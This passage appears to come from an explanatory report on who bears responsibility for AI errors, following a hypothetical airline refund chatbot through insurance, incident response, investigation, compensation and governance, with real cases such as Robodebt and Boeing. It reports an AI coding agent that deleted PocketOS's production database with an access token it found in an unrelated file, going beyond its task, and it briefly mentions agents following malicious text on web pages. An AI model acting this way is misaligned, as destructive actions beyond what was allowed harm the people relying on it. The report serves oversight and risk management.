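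Combining many companies' records helps, but it is still slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, an insurer would need about 2,300 company-years of records from companies that retest and as many from companies that don't. With 500 customers of each kind, collecting these records would take nearly five years. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete would double about 14 times in that period, at the pace that Trout and colleagues describe.

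Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use performance evaluations to set premiums instead of waiting for claims. An evaluator can put thousands of refund questions to the airline's assistant within days, which is much easier than testing how a nuclear reactor fails. The results would give the insurer the information it needs to reward a careful company. But nobody yet knows how closely error rates in such tests predict the cost of claims.

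Insurers may also be reluctant to demand the tests. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to press for quick, undemanding assessments, as they did in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff also point out that experts have not agreed on which AI safeguards work best, so even a strict insurer might require the wrong ones.

Insurers that exclude AI losses avoid these difficulties, though CSIS describes this as regulating by withdrawal. An exclusion removes moral hazard because the company again bears the whole loss and has the full $150,000 incentive to buy the control. But a company with few assets may still take too little care, and its customers may not get their money back.

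For the next few years, AI insurers will probably require some basic safeguards and set most premiums by a company's size, industry and use of AI. Discounts large enough to pay for better testing are likely to be rare, especially on small policies. Before renewal, the airline can ask its insurer how much retesting every update would lower the premium, and what proof the insurer would need. If the premium wouldn't change, the airline should decide whether to retest as if it had no insurance, and count the losses of customers who might never claim.

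## What to do once an error has reached customers

By the time an employee connects the complaints on day 45, 6,000 of the airline's customers have received wrong advice, and another 133 will receive it every day until someone stops the assistant. The table lists the steps the airline has to take, in order, and the help it can expect. Several steps can overlap, and the first four should begin on the first day of the response.

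| Step | What the auditor can contribute | What the insurer can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop or restrict the assistant | Very little at short notice | A hotline and emergency contacts |
| 2. Save the logs and the exact model version | A list of the records the last audit used | A list of the records its adjuster will need |
| 3. Return to a safe version | Test results for the version it examined | Outside technicians, if the policy covers them |
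| 4. Notify the insurer | A dated report on the assistant's earlier condition | A first view on cover, and limits on what the airline may promise |
| 5. Identify everyone affected | A check on whether the search missed anyone | Possibly the cost, under first-party cover |
| 6. Correct the record | A check of the corrected fare documents | Little |
| 7. Tell customers | Confirmation that the notice matches the findings | Comments on the wording, and sometimes a call centre |
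| 8. Compensate customers | A check of a sample of payments | Consent, then the covered amount |
| 9. Find the cause | Its working papers | Forensic specialists |
| 10. Retest before restart | New tests, preferably by a different firm | Pressure to test properly, since it might pay for a second error |

### Stopping the assistant and saving the evidence

The airline can send refund questions to staff and let the assistant keep answering the rest. If it switched off the whole assistant, staff would have to take over about 33,000 conversations a day. At ten minutes each, that would take almost 700 people working eight-hour days. Refund questions come to about 1,700 a day, which 35 people could answer. The airline would need a filter to pick these questions out. If the filter missed one in twenty, about 83 a day would still reach the assistant, and about seven customers a day would get wrong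 advice. That may be acceptable for a few days, but not for weeks. If the assistant can also issue refunds, engineers can withdraw its access to payments and let it keep answering other questions.

Before engineers restore the earlier version, they should copy the faulty one, because restoring can overwrite it. Morgan Lewis' *Keys to Success in Cyber Incident Response in 2026* (2026) advises companies to weigh preserving evidence against the need to get systems running again. The airline can easily do both, because staff can answer refund questions for the few hours that copying takes. It should save:

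- the full conversations, with times and any booking numbers
- the exact name of each model version and the date it went live (a label such as "latest" is useless, because the provider can change which model it refers to)
- the assistant's instructions, settings and filters
- the fare documents that the search function retrieved for each answer
- a record of any actions the assistant took
- the approvals and test results for the update, including evidence that a test didn't happen

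The airline should also suspend any automatic deletion of these records and ask the vendor in writing to do the same. Some evidence may be outside both companies' control. Trout and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows malicious text on a web page. The page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

The earlier version may also be unsafe. If the error came from a fare document that the airline uploaded on the day of the update, the earlier version would repeat it. Staff should therefore test that version with a few hundred refund questions before customers use it again. If an auditor examined it, staff can compare their results with the auditor's report. If the provider has withdrawn it, staff will have to keep answering refund questions themselves until a repaired version is ready.

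The airline should check with its insurer before it hires outside help. If it hires its own AI specialist in a hurry, it may have to pay the bill itself. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, interviewed 29 experts and studied 480 partnerships between 24 insurers and incident response firms. They found that insurers control which firms their policyholders use. *Cyber Incident Response*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends choosing a lawyer and a forensic investigator and reviewing the cyber policy before anything goes wrong. The insurer's list of approved firms may include experts on hackers but nobody who can repair a chatbot, so the airline should ask who is on it when it buys the policy.

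### The PocketOS deletion

Some AI errors finish before anyone can intervene. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. While the data was still missing, the company's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It found an access token for Railway in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, unaware that it also allowed the deletion of production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the same volume. The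 newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct recent bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

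Railway eventually recovered the whole database. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, as its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but the agent had used Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

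Other customers were less fortunate. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported on Railway's support forum, in *Postgress volume lost*, deleting the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same help PocketOS had received. Railway's staff answered that the two cases were very different because the company's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume.

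PocketOS's recovery depended on a copy that the agent could not reach. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends separate exports. An auditor could have found the token's excessive permissions and the badly placed backups in advance, but neither an auditor nor an insurer could have restored the missing data afterwards.

An insurer might not have paid for the disruption either. Cyber policies can cover system recovery and interrupted business, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But Salangsang uses PocketOS as an example of a loss that may not trigger such a policy, because there was no intruder.

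### What the airline may say and pay before the insurer agrees

The airline should notify its insurer on the day it discovers the error, even if no customer has claimed yet. Many claims-made policies let a company report an error that is likely to lead to claims, so that later claims fall under the policy in force at the time of the report. If the update went live on 1 December and an employee noticed the problem on 20 December, the airline could report it before the policy renewed on 1 January. If nobody noticed until 14 January, any AI exclusion that the insurer added at renewal could apply.

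The report should give facts such as dates, versions and the estimated number of customers affected. The airline shouldn't guess at the cause, because it may have to withdraw the guess later. It should send the same facts to any excess insurers and to the vendor, since an indemnity may also require prompt notice.

Liability policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit liability, promise compensation or settle a claim without the insurer's consent. Without this rule, a company could buy its customers' goodwill with the insurer's money, or concede a claim that it would have won. If the airline paid out $3.6 million without consent, the insurer might refuse to reimburse that payment and cover only the $650,000 of defence costs above the retention. In some jurisdictions, the insurer could refuse only if it showed that the payment had harmed its interests.

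But customers need the correct information immediately. Suppose 1,500 of the 6,000 have not flown yet and can still apply for the reduced fare. If the airline tells them in time, it prevents $900,000 of the loss. If it waits three weeks for the insurer's approval, many of them will have flown.

The airline can avoid most of this conflict by separating the correction from any offer of money. It could write, "Between 1 December and 14 January, our assistant gave some customers wrong information about refunds. You must apply before you travel." This tells customers what happened and helps them protect themselves, without conceding that the airline was negligent or owes anyone a particular sum. A claimant could still use the message as evidence that the advice was wrong, but the transcripts already prove that.

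The airline may also be able to apologise safely. Under British Columbia's Apology Act, an apology is not an admission of fault and does not affect insurance cover. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress is not by itself an admission of negligence. Other places offer less protection, so a lawyer should check the wording for each country where the airline has customers.

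The airline could send the insurer the draft and ask for comments within 24 hours. If it gets no answer, it should probably send customers the factual correction anyway. The risk to its cover is small, and the correction reduces the claims the insurer might have to pay. It should wait longer before paying compensation, but not indefinitely. If consent takes weeks, the airline may decide repaying its customers is worth the risk of losing some of its insurance payout.

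It's better to settle this when buying the policy. The airline could ask for a clause that bars the insurer from unreasonably withholding or delaying consent, or for advance approval of refunds up to $600 per customer. No policy can override a legal duty to report. If the error also exposed personal data, for instance, EU law generally gives the airline 72 hours to notify the regulator.

### Finding and repaying everyone affected

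In 45 days, the assistant handles about 75,000 conversations on refunds, of which 6,000 contain wrong advice. Reading all 75,000 at two minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Software can find the likely errors much faster for staff to check, but this search will miss some of them. If it found 95% of the wrong answers, it would miss 300 customers, who lost $180,000 between them.

An auditor can estimate how many customers the search missed by reading a random sample of the refund conversations it cleared. With 300 wrong answers among roughly 69,000 cleared conversations, a sample of 1,000 should contain about four. The airline would then know it had to improve the search.

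Transcripts alone won't identify everyone affected, because some customers may have used the chat without logging in or giving a booking number. The airline should also search its complaints and the refund requests that staff refused, email everyone who booked during the period of the error, and put a notice on its website. It should keep the notice up for months, because some customers will only apply for their refund later.

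Next, the airline has to correct its records. Staff should reopen every refund request they refused for being late, remove any notes that blame the customer, and replace outdated fare documents. Otherwise, a customer could receive a letter about the error and then hear from the call centre that the refusal stands.

Call centre staff also need to know what happened. In *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*, Hinton (2026) recounts that an airline cancelled his flight and sent an automated email with a new booking that didn't match the one in its app. He waited 40 minutes on hold, and the representative then would not take responsibility for the email because, she said, "AI sends those emails". He later claimed compensation under European passenger rules and won. The airline should give its staff a short explanation of the error and the authority to correct bookings.

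The airline should refund customers without requiring an application when it knows what they lost. It already has a record of the fare and usually the payment details. It should also ask about other costs, such as a hotel, and let customers dispute the amount. An auditor can recalculate a sample of payments, but the board should decide how generous to be in doubtful cases. For example, the airline may have no proof that a customer relied on the advice, but demanding proof from 6,000 people could cost more than it saves.

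### Who should investigate

The investigators have to explain why the assistant gave wrong advice and why nobody noticed for 45 days. Trout and colleagues recommend examining the system's design, the circumstances in which it failed, and errors in how the AI interpreted information, reasoned or acted. They also want investigators to examine management decisions, as aviation investigators do. If the investigators conclude only that the chatbot hallucinated, the airline won't know what to repair.

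Investigators can look for the technical cause by putting the same 300 refund questions to different versions of the assistant, changing one component at a time. If the new model gives 24 wrong answers and the old model gives none with the same instructions and documents, the model update probably caused the error. If both give about 24, investigators should examine the documents and instructions. They should run each test several times because the same question can produce different answers.

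The result could also determine who pays. If the policy excludes faults in the underlying model, the insurer benefits if the model is found to be at fault, while the airline benefits if its own settings are. Trout and colleagues suggest testing the model without the vendor's additions. This test would be fair only if investigators supplied the correct fare rule with each question, because a general-purpose model can't be expected to know it.

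An AI agent's own explanation of an error is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what caused the action. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it produced what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The record of commands is more reliable, and it showed which token the agent used and what it deleted. But the companies still disagreed about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that Railway didn't allow customers to limit their tokens, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

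The auditor that passed the assistant shouldn't lead the investigation. It may have tested an earlier version correctly, but it has an interest in concluding that the fault arose later or lay outside the audit's scope, and the airline might sue it. It knows the system, though, so it should give the investigators its test questions, results and notes, and answer their questions. The vendor and the airline managers who approved the update have similar conflicts of interest. The board should appoint a lead investigator who worked on neither the audit nor the assistant.

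In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 experts about how companies respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers who direct the response often slow it down with extra contractual and communication steps, advise technicians not to write down repairs or produce formal reports, and restrict access to any documents that do exist.

The lawyers do this because documents they commission may be privileged, meaning that the company doesn't have to give them to its opponents in court, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. If nobody writes a report, claimants, regulators and journalists also have less to find. For an airline that might face 6,000 claimants, a written record that it skipped the retest could be expensive.

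But secrecy can also cause harm. If the vendor supplies the same assistant to other airlines, those airlines' customers may be getting the same wrong advice. The airline's own engineers may repeat the mistake if nobody records what they learned. Secrecy may not protect the airline much either, because facts are generally not privileged, as Morgan Lewis notes. A court could still learn that the error lasted 45 days and that staff had not retested the assistant.

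The airline could therefore commission two documents. Its lawyers would write a confidential assessment of its legal position, and the investigators would write a factual report with the timeline, versions, cause and repair. The airline would give the factual report to its board, the vendor and the insurer, and publish a summary. These disclosures would help some claimants, at a cost to the airline, but it owes many of them money anyway. Insurers could make such reports more common. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers require a structured report before settling a major claim, and that governments create a database for anonymous reports, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation.

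### Testing the repair

The repaired assistant has to answer the questions that the faulty one got wrong, but engineers may have corrected those answers without removing the cause of the errors. A new auditor should therefore also write questions that the engineers haven't seen. If 3,000 refund conversations contained no errors, the airline could be 95% confident that the assistant would give no more than about 50 wrong answers a month.

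The airline can then send 5% of refund conversations to the assistant, about 83 a day, while staff answer the rest. If the repair had failed and the error rate were still 8%, employees who read all 83 answers would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one error on the first day. During this trial, an employee should approve each answer before the customer sees it, so that a failed repair doesn't mislead more customers.

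### Which harms the airline can repair

Refunds are among the easiest losses to repair. The table shows how much harder other AI errors are to put right.

| Harm | Best available repair | What a payout and a later audit leave unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money, such as a $600 refund | Return it with interest | The time without the money, and the losses of customers whom nobody identifies |
| A wrong decision that someone can reopen, such as a refused benefit | Reverse it and pay what is owed | Debt, stress or hardship while the decision stood |
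| An expired chance, such as a missed flight, job or treatment | Pay compensation, or offer a new chance if one exists | The event, the job or the lost period of care |
| Disclosed personal data | Warn people, replace passwords and cards, and ask recipients to delete it | Copies that nobody can trace, and facts that people can't change |
| Injury or death | Provide care and pay the injured person or the family | Permanent injury, and the life that was lost |

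Even if the insurer pays in full, the airline returns $600 to every customer it can find, and a new auditor finds no errors, some harm remains. The refund comes too late for a customer who couldn't pay a bill in January without that money, and anyone who used the chat anonymously and never saw the notice gets nothing. The audit addresses neither harm, because it covers only the repaired assistant, not what happened to the people who used the faulty one.

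Even when a decision can be reopened, whether it gets corrected can depend on the affected person's persistence. Airline staff who refused a refund in December can approve it in February. But if the airline reviews only the refusals that customers appeal, it will miss the customers who gave up.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Money can take many years to reach people even when everyone agrees they should have it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example, although it used simple automated calculations, not modern AI. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, explains how the scheme worked.

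The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight when claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. The calculation would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits. If someone couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

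Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It kept using the method even though it had received legal advice that the method was unlawful and a tribunal had rejected it in many individual cases. A company could make the same mistake by refunding each customer who complains without looking for others with the same problem.

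| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The scheme begins |
| November 2019 | The scheme ends, and a class action begins |
| Late 2020 | The government pays most refunds |
| September 2022 | People receive about A$112 million from a first settlement |
| July 2023 | A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, publishes its report |
| June 2026 | The court approves another A$475 million in compensation |
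| October 2026 to March 2027 | Expected period for fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 |
| From mid-2028 | Expected start of payments for individually assessed losses |

The dates for refunds and the first settlement come from Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, which describes the 2022 payments as similar to the interest people could have earned on their money. The expected dates come from the agency's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. Someone who received a demand in 2015 and suffered a serious psychiatric illness as a result could therefore wait 13 years for full compensation, with a cap of A$50,000 for the illness.

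The second settlement came about because the Royal Commission disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The documents supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. This is a strong argument against hiding an investigation's findings, because people who settle without them may accept far too little.

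Many people will receive nothing from the second settlement. About 125,000 of the 433,000 people (29%) registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some who didn't register may not have been eligible, and the refunds were separate from the settlement. Still, if the airline required applications and only 29% of its customers applied, about 4,300 people would remain out of pocket, by a total of $2.6 million.

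Paying compensation is complicated and expensive. The Australian government will pay up to A$60 million to administer the second Robodebt settlement. It also had to stop the payments from reducing people's benefits, and the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* describes new laws for this purpose.

Beach writes of many documented deaths connected to the scheme's demands. Some people close to those who died can now claim for their own psychiatric illness, but Beach describes the suffering as something "for which no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

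### Expired treatment

A health insurer can reverse a denial of coverage, but sometimes only after the patient needed the care. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, the estate of Gene Lokken and other claimants allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny elderly patients care after they left hospital. When the case began in November 2023, Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reported that it could involve thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

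According to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the claimants allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. This figure covers only the patients who appealed, though social media posts have called it a 90% "error rate". If 50 out of 1,000 patients who were denied appealed and 45 won, 45 of the denials were wrong, and nobody would know how many of the other 950 denials were wrong.

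A successful appeal can restore payment but not the weeks of rehabilitation a patient missed while waiting. Lokken has died, so his estate can recover only money. The case is still undecided. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm. In September, Potter (2026) wrote in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the case had survived a major legal challenge.

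### Disclosed data

If the airline's assistant showed one passenger another's passport details, the airline could ask the recipient to delete them but couldn't be sure no copy remained. The passenger whose details were exposed could get a new passport but couldn't change their date of birth.

The breach at Mercor, the AI recruiting company, shows the problem on a much larger scale, although attackers caused it rather than a chatbot's mistake. The claims in the lawsuits against Mercor are still allegations. The suits could lead to compensation and better security, but Mercor can't retrieve every copy of the data the attackers may have made or sold.

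### Injury and death

Trout and colleagues note that lawsuits over AI errors once concerned matters such as invented refund policies but now include wrongful death claims. In one of the best-known cases, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of talking with one of the chatbots, and she alleged the product had contributed to his death.

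In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026, the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, so the court will probably not rule on whether the chatbot caused the death. A settlement can give the family money, and audits may help make the product safer for other children, but neither can bring back her son.

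## What the company must still do and decide itself

Because some harm from AI errors is permanent, a company has to prevent errors or catch them early. It can pay outsiders for much of this work, such as reading transcripts or writing test questions. But its own managers have to decide what an AI system may do, whether a new version is good enough and when to switch it off.

### Cost, explanation and control

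"Responsibility" for an AI error can mean bearing the cost, having to explain the decisions that led to it, or having the power to change the system.

An insurer can cover part of the cost. For the 45-day error, it pays $4.25 million of the airline's $8.8 million if it treats the losses as one claim. An auditor can help explain the error, for instance by establishing that nobody retested the assistant after the December update. But only the airline's managers can explain why they let an untested version advise customers.

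Neither the insurer nor the auditor can change the assistant. On day 5 of the error, for example, neither can redirect refund questions from the assistant to staff.

The person at a company who has to explain an AI error may lack the power to stop it. Suppose the airline's head of customer service has to explain the AI's wrong advice, but only the vendor can restore the earlier version of the system. The airline should negotiate the right to delay or reverse updates. It should also build a switch into its own website that sends refund questions to staff, so it can stop the harm without waiting for the vendor.

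### Decisions that outsiders can't make

An auditor can check whether the assistant meets a pass mark, but the airline has to set it. At 99.9% accuracy on refund questions, the assistant would still give about 50 wrong answers a month and cost customers $30,000. No test can settle whether shorter queues justify that, because it depends on how the airline wants to treat its customers.

The airline must also decide which jobs to give the assistant, whether to release an update, which audit findings to fix first and how generously to compensate people. These decisions require authority over the airline's staff and budget. An auditor that made them would later have to audit its own choices. An insurer would have a different conflict of interest, because it saves money when customers don't claim.

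### Internal controls and their owners

Each control needs one named owner, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The job titles in the table are only examples.

| Control | Owner at the airline | The owner's task |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Chief information officer | List each system, its vendor, its version, the data it can reach and what it can do |
| Limits on what an agent may do | Finance director, for any system that can pay money | Set the largest single payment and the daily total |
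| Approval of model changes | Product manager for the assistant | Block every update until it passes a retest |
| Daily sampling | Quality manager from outside the assistant's team | Have staff review conversations and report errors the same day |
| Complaint signals | Head of customer relations | Count complaints that mention the assistant and investigate any jump |
| Authority to stop the system | Duty manager on each shift | Send questions to staff without asking for permission |
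| Tracking of audit findings | Head of internal audit | Give each finding an owner and a date, and check the repair |
| Reports to the board | Chief risk officer | Report errors, untested updates and overdue repairs |

A company with many systems needs more detail than this. The assessment method from Kim and colleagues includes a matrix showing how involved each group, from managers to users, is at each stage of a system's life. A company could draw up a similar matrix before any assessor arrives.

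Limits on an agent matter most when it can cause a loss faster than anyone can react. If the airline lets its assistant issue refunds but caps the total at $20,000 a day, the assistant can't refund more than $900,000 during a fault that lasts 45 days. The payment system should enforce the cap, because an agent might not follow a written instruction.

Complaints could have revealed the refund error early. If only one in twenty affected customers complained, the airline would eventually receive about seven similar complaints a day. A person should check how the airline sorts them. If the assistant handles complaints, it might repeat the wrong rule or misfile them.

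The duty manager needs to know that a false alarm is acceptable. If the assistant is stopped for a day, staff would need about 280 hours to answer that day's refund questions, which costs $11,200 at $40 an hour. If the fault is real, each day of delay costs customers $80,000. Stopping the assistant for a day is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about one in seven, even without counting the airline's own legal costs.

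The company must also consider upcoming events when it sets a deadline for fixing each audit finding. If the auditor reports in October that nobody retests updates, the company must fix this before the next update, and the product manager should refuse to install any update until it does.

### How much daily sampling would have changed

At the airline's error rate, a random sample of 200 conversations has a 55% chance (1 − 0.996^200) of including wrong refund advice. If employees review a new sample every day, they find the fault after 1.8 days on average. By then about 240 customers have received wrong advice. The chance that employees miss the fault five days in a row is about 2%.

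This assumes that reviewers recognise every error and the airline acts at once. If reviewers miss one error in five, the averages rise to 2.1 days and 280 customers. A slow response does more damage. If the reviewer's report sits in a manager's inbox for five days, another 670 customers get wrong advice.

The table compares daily sampling with the two outside protections, each on its own.

| Protection | Customers with wrong advice, on average | Their losses |
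|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | $3.6 million |
| Liability policy | 6,000 | $3.6 million |
| Annual audit on a fixed date | 5,630 | $3.4 million |
| Daily review of 200 random conversations | 240 | $145,000 |
| Daily review of 36 refund conversations | 140 | $84,000 |

The annual audit has about a one-in-eight chance of falling within the 45 days. When it does, it falls halfway through on average, so an auditor who finds the fault immediately spares about 3,000 customers. Averaged over all possible audit dates, that is 370 customers. An audit before the update could spare many more if it led the airline to retest every new version.

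The policy changes who pays for the error but not how many people the error affects. With daily reviews of 200 conversations, the airline would owe customers about $145,000. That is below its $250,000 retention, so it would probably get nothing from its insurer and still be millions of dollars better off than without the reviews.

Reviewing 36 refund conversations a day works better than reviewing 200 random ones because the errors are concentrated there. At two minutes per conversation and $40 an hour, it also costs less, about $17,500 a year instead of $97,000. If the chance of such a fault is 2% a year, the smaller sample prevents an average of $70,000 in customers' losses. The airline should still review a modest random sample of its other conversations.

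One wrong answer doesn't prove that the assistant has a widespread fault, but the reviewer can check immediately by reading another 50 refund conversations, which takes less than two hours. If the assistant gives wrong advice in 8% of them, there is a 98% chance of finding at least one more error. If it meets the 99.9% standard, the chance is only 5%. The airline could therefore adopt a rule that a second error stops the assistant from answering refund questions.

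Sampling is little help against an agent that does damage within seconds, so the company has to rely on limits, backups and human approval instead.

### What directors have to do

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee a serious risk. These suits, called Caremark claims after a 1996 case, are very hard to win, as *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) shows.

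In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Shareholders argued in a lawsuit that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings about manufacturing problems. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

Directors have to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and then to monitor it. They can be liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore it. Even gross carelessness isn't enough. A warning counts against them only if it clearly points to a breach of the law or serious damage to the company, and is closely connected to what later went wrong. Zurn also distinguishes legal risks from ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, where directors have wide discretion.

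Boeing's board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Its safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and Boeing aimed to inform directors of significant incidents within about 24 hours. This record protected the directors in court, but it didn't prevent the door plug from coming off. Zurn notes that much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the accident, so a board can receive a lot of information without learning what it most needs to know.

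How these rules apply to AI is uncertain. According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May. The insurance executive Ray Ash says in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026) that boards are struggling to define reasonable oversight, because AI generally isn't a core product outside technology companies.

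The airline's directors would probably not be liable for an error that nobody had noticed. They would be more likely to be liable if they had read the October audit report, understood that the airline was probably misleading customers illegally, and chosen to do nothing. Even then, the money from a successful claim against them would normally go to the airline, not to the 6,000 customers.

Managers may have similar duties. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that a Delaware court extended oversight duties to officers within their own areas, though lawyers still debate this. It also notes that companies increasingly use AI to filter the complaints and compliance data that boards rely on. A faulty filter could hide problems the directors need to see.

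Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, make sure problems reach the right people and get fixed, and record their discussions as they happen. For the refund assistant, a one-page quarterly report to the board should be enough. It could list the number of conversations staff reviewed, the errors they found, the time it took to stop each fault, any updates that went live without a retest, and overdue audit findings. The board should hear immediately about an error on the scale of the airline's.

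### Outsourcing under European financial law

Delaware's rules concern directors' duties to the company and its shareholders. Financial regulators go further by specifying what the company itself must do when it buys technology from others.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. It covers digital services in general, so it would normally apply to a chatbot that a bank licenses from a vendor. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology suppliers remains "fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations. Under Article 6, firms may hire outsiders to verify their compliance with the rules on technology risk, but they remain fully responsible for that verification. A bank with a faulty chatbot therefore couldn't satisfy its regulator by producing its vendor's certificate.

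A company remains responsible even when its supplier is regulated under another law. In *3501* (2026), EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, considered a mobile network operator that also sold security services to a financial firm. The operator was covered by a separate cybersecurity law and questioned whether it had to accept DORA's contract terms. EIOPA answered that the financial firm's responsibility "cannot be delegated" and that the contract had to comply with DORA.

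The law still lets a firm recover money from its supplier, and the two can divide the cost by contract, but the duty to comply stays with the firm. The law also requires the firm to secure some of the power it needs to comply. For important services, the contract must give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a tested plan for leaving that supplier.

Several of DORA's rules match the airline's list of controls:

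- Firms must keep an inventory of their systems and suppliers, and update it after every major change.
- Changes to systems must be "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified".
- Firms must set alert thresholds and include customer complaints in their procedures for escalating problems.
- Most firms must have a formal process for fixing critical findings from internal audits.
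- The board bears the ultimate responsibility for technology risk. It must hear about major incidents and suppliers' planned material changes, and its members must keep their knowledge up to date.

American bank regulators have been less demanding about AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on guidance that three federal agencies revised in April, says the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, though banks must still follow other laws. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

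DORA doesn't apply to an airline's refund assistant, but the airline could use it as a free checklist. The law's text can't show how well the controls it requires work in practice.

### Whether outside protections weaken internal care

An insured company has less to lose from an error, but audits and insurance could also make it careless unintentionally. A certificate can make everyone think someone else is checking the assistant. If an auditor finds no errors in 3,000 conversations in October, a manager under pressure to save money may cancel the daily reviews. Staff may also spend their time preparing documents for the auditor instead of reading what the assistant tells customers.

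This worry has some support. Kim and colleagues write that audits are supposed to hold organisations accountable for their AI systems but rarely do. They cite research attributing this partly to auditors who focus on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it.

Insurers may also be too easily reassured. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing AI agents. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because management can be adequate without being mature. But an underwriter who assumes controls are in place has little reason to ask for proof.

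On the other hand, an audit date or a policy renewal gives managers a deadline for work they might otherwise postpone. Outsiders also ask questions that employees have stopped asking. Kim and colleagues tried their method on two real systems and found early evidence that it could reveal problems specific to each, though two systems are too few to show how often this happens.

Insurers can also make companies keep useful records. The insurance executive Bryan Boyle told Risk & Insurance that underwriters look for strong audit trails and people who can override a model's decision. An academic told ITPro that governance that exists only on paper "won't satisfy a serious underwriter". If the airline keeps full logs to satisfy its insurer, it can also use them for its daily reviews.

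Neither side has much direct evidence. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how carefully similar companies check their AI systems before and after they buy an audit or a policy. The effect probably depends on whether managers treat the audit or policy as a replacement for their own checks. The airline can look for this effect by tracking whether its staff review fewer conversations each month after a good audit.

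The airline can also ask the auditor to test the reviewers. Boeing had a programme of deliberately leaving debris on aircraft to see whether inspectors found it, according to the reports that Zurn cites. The airline's auditor could slip 20 invented wrong answers into the daily samples over a month. If reviewers caught only 12, the airline would know that its sampling was much weaker than the calculations assumed.

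### How mature companies' AI governance is

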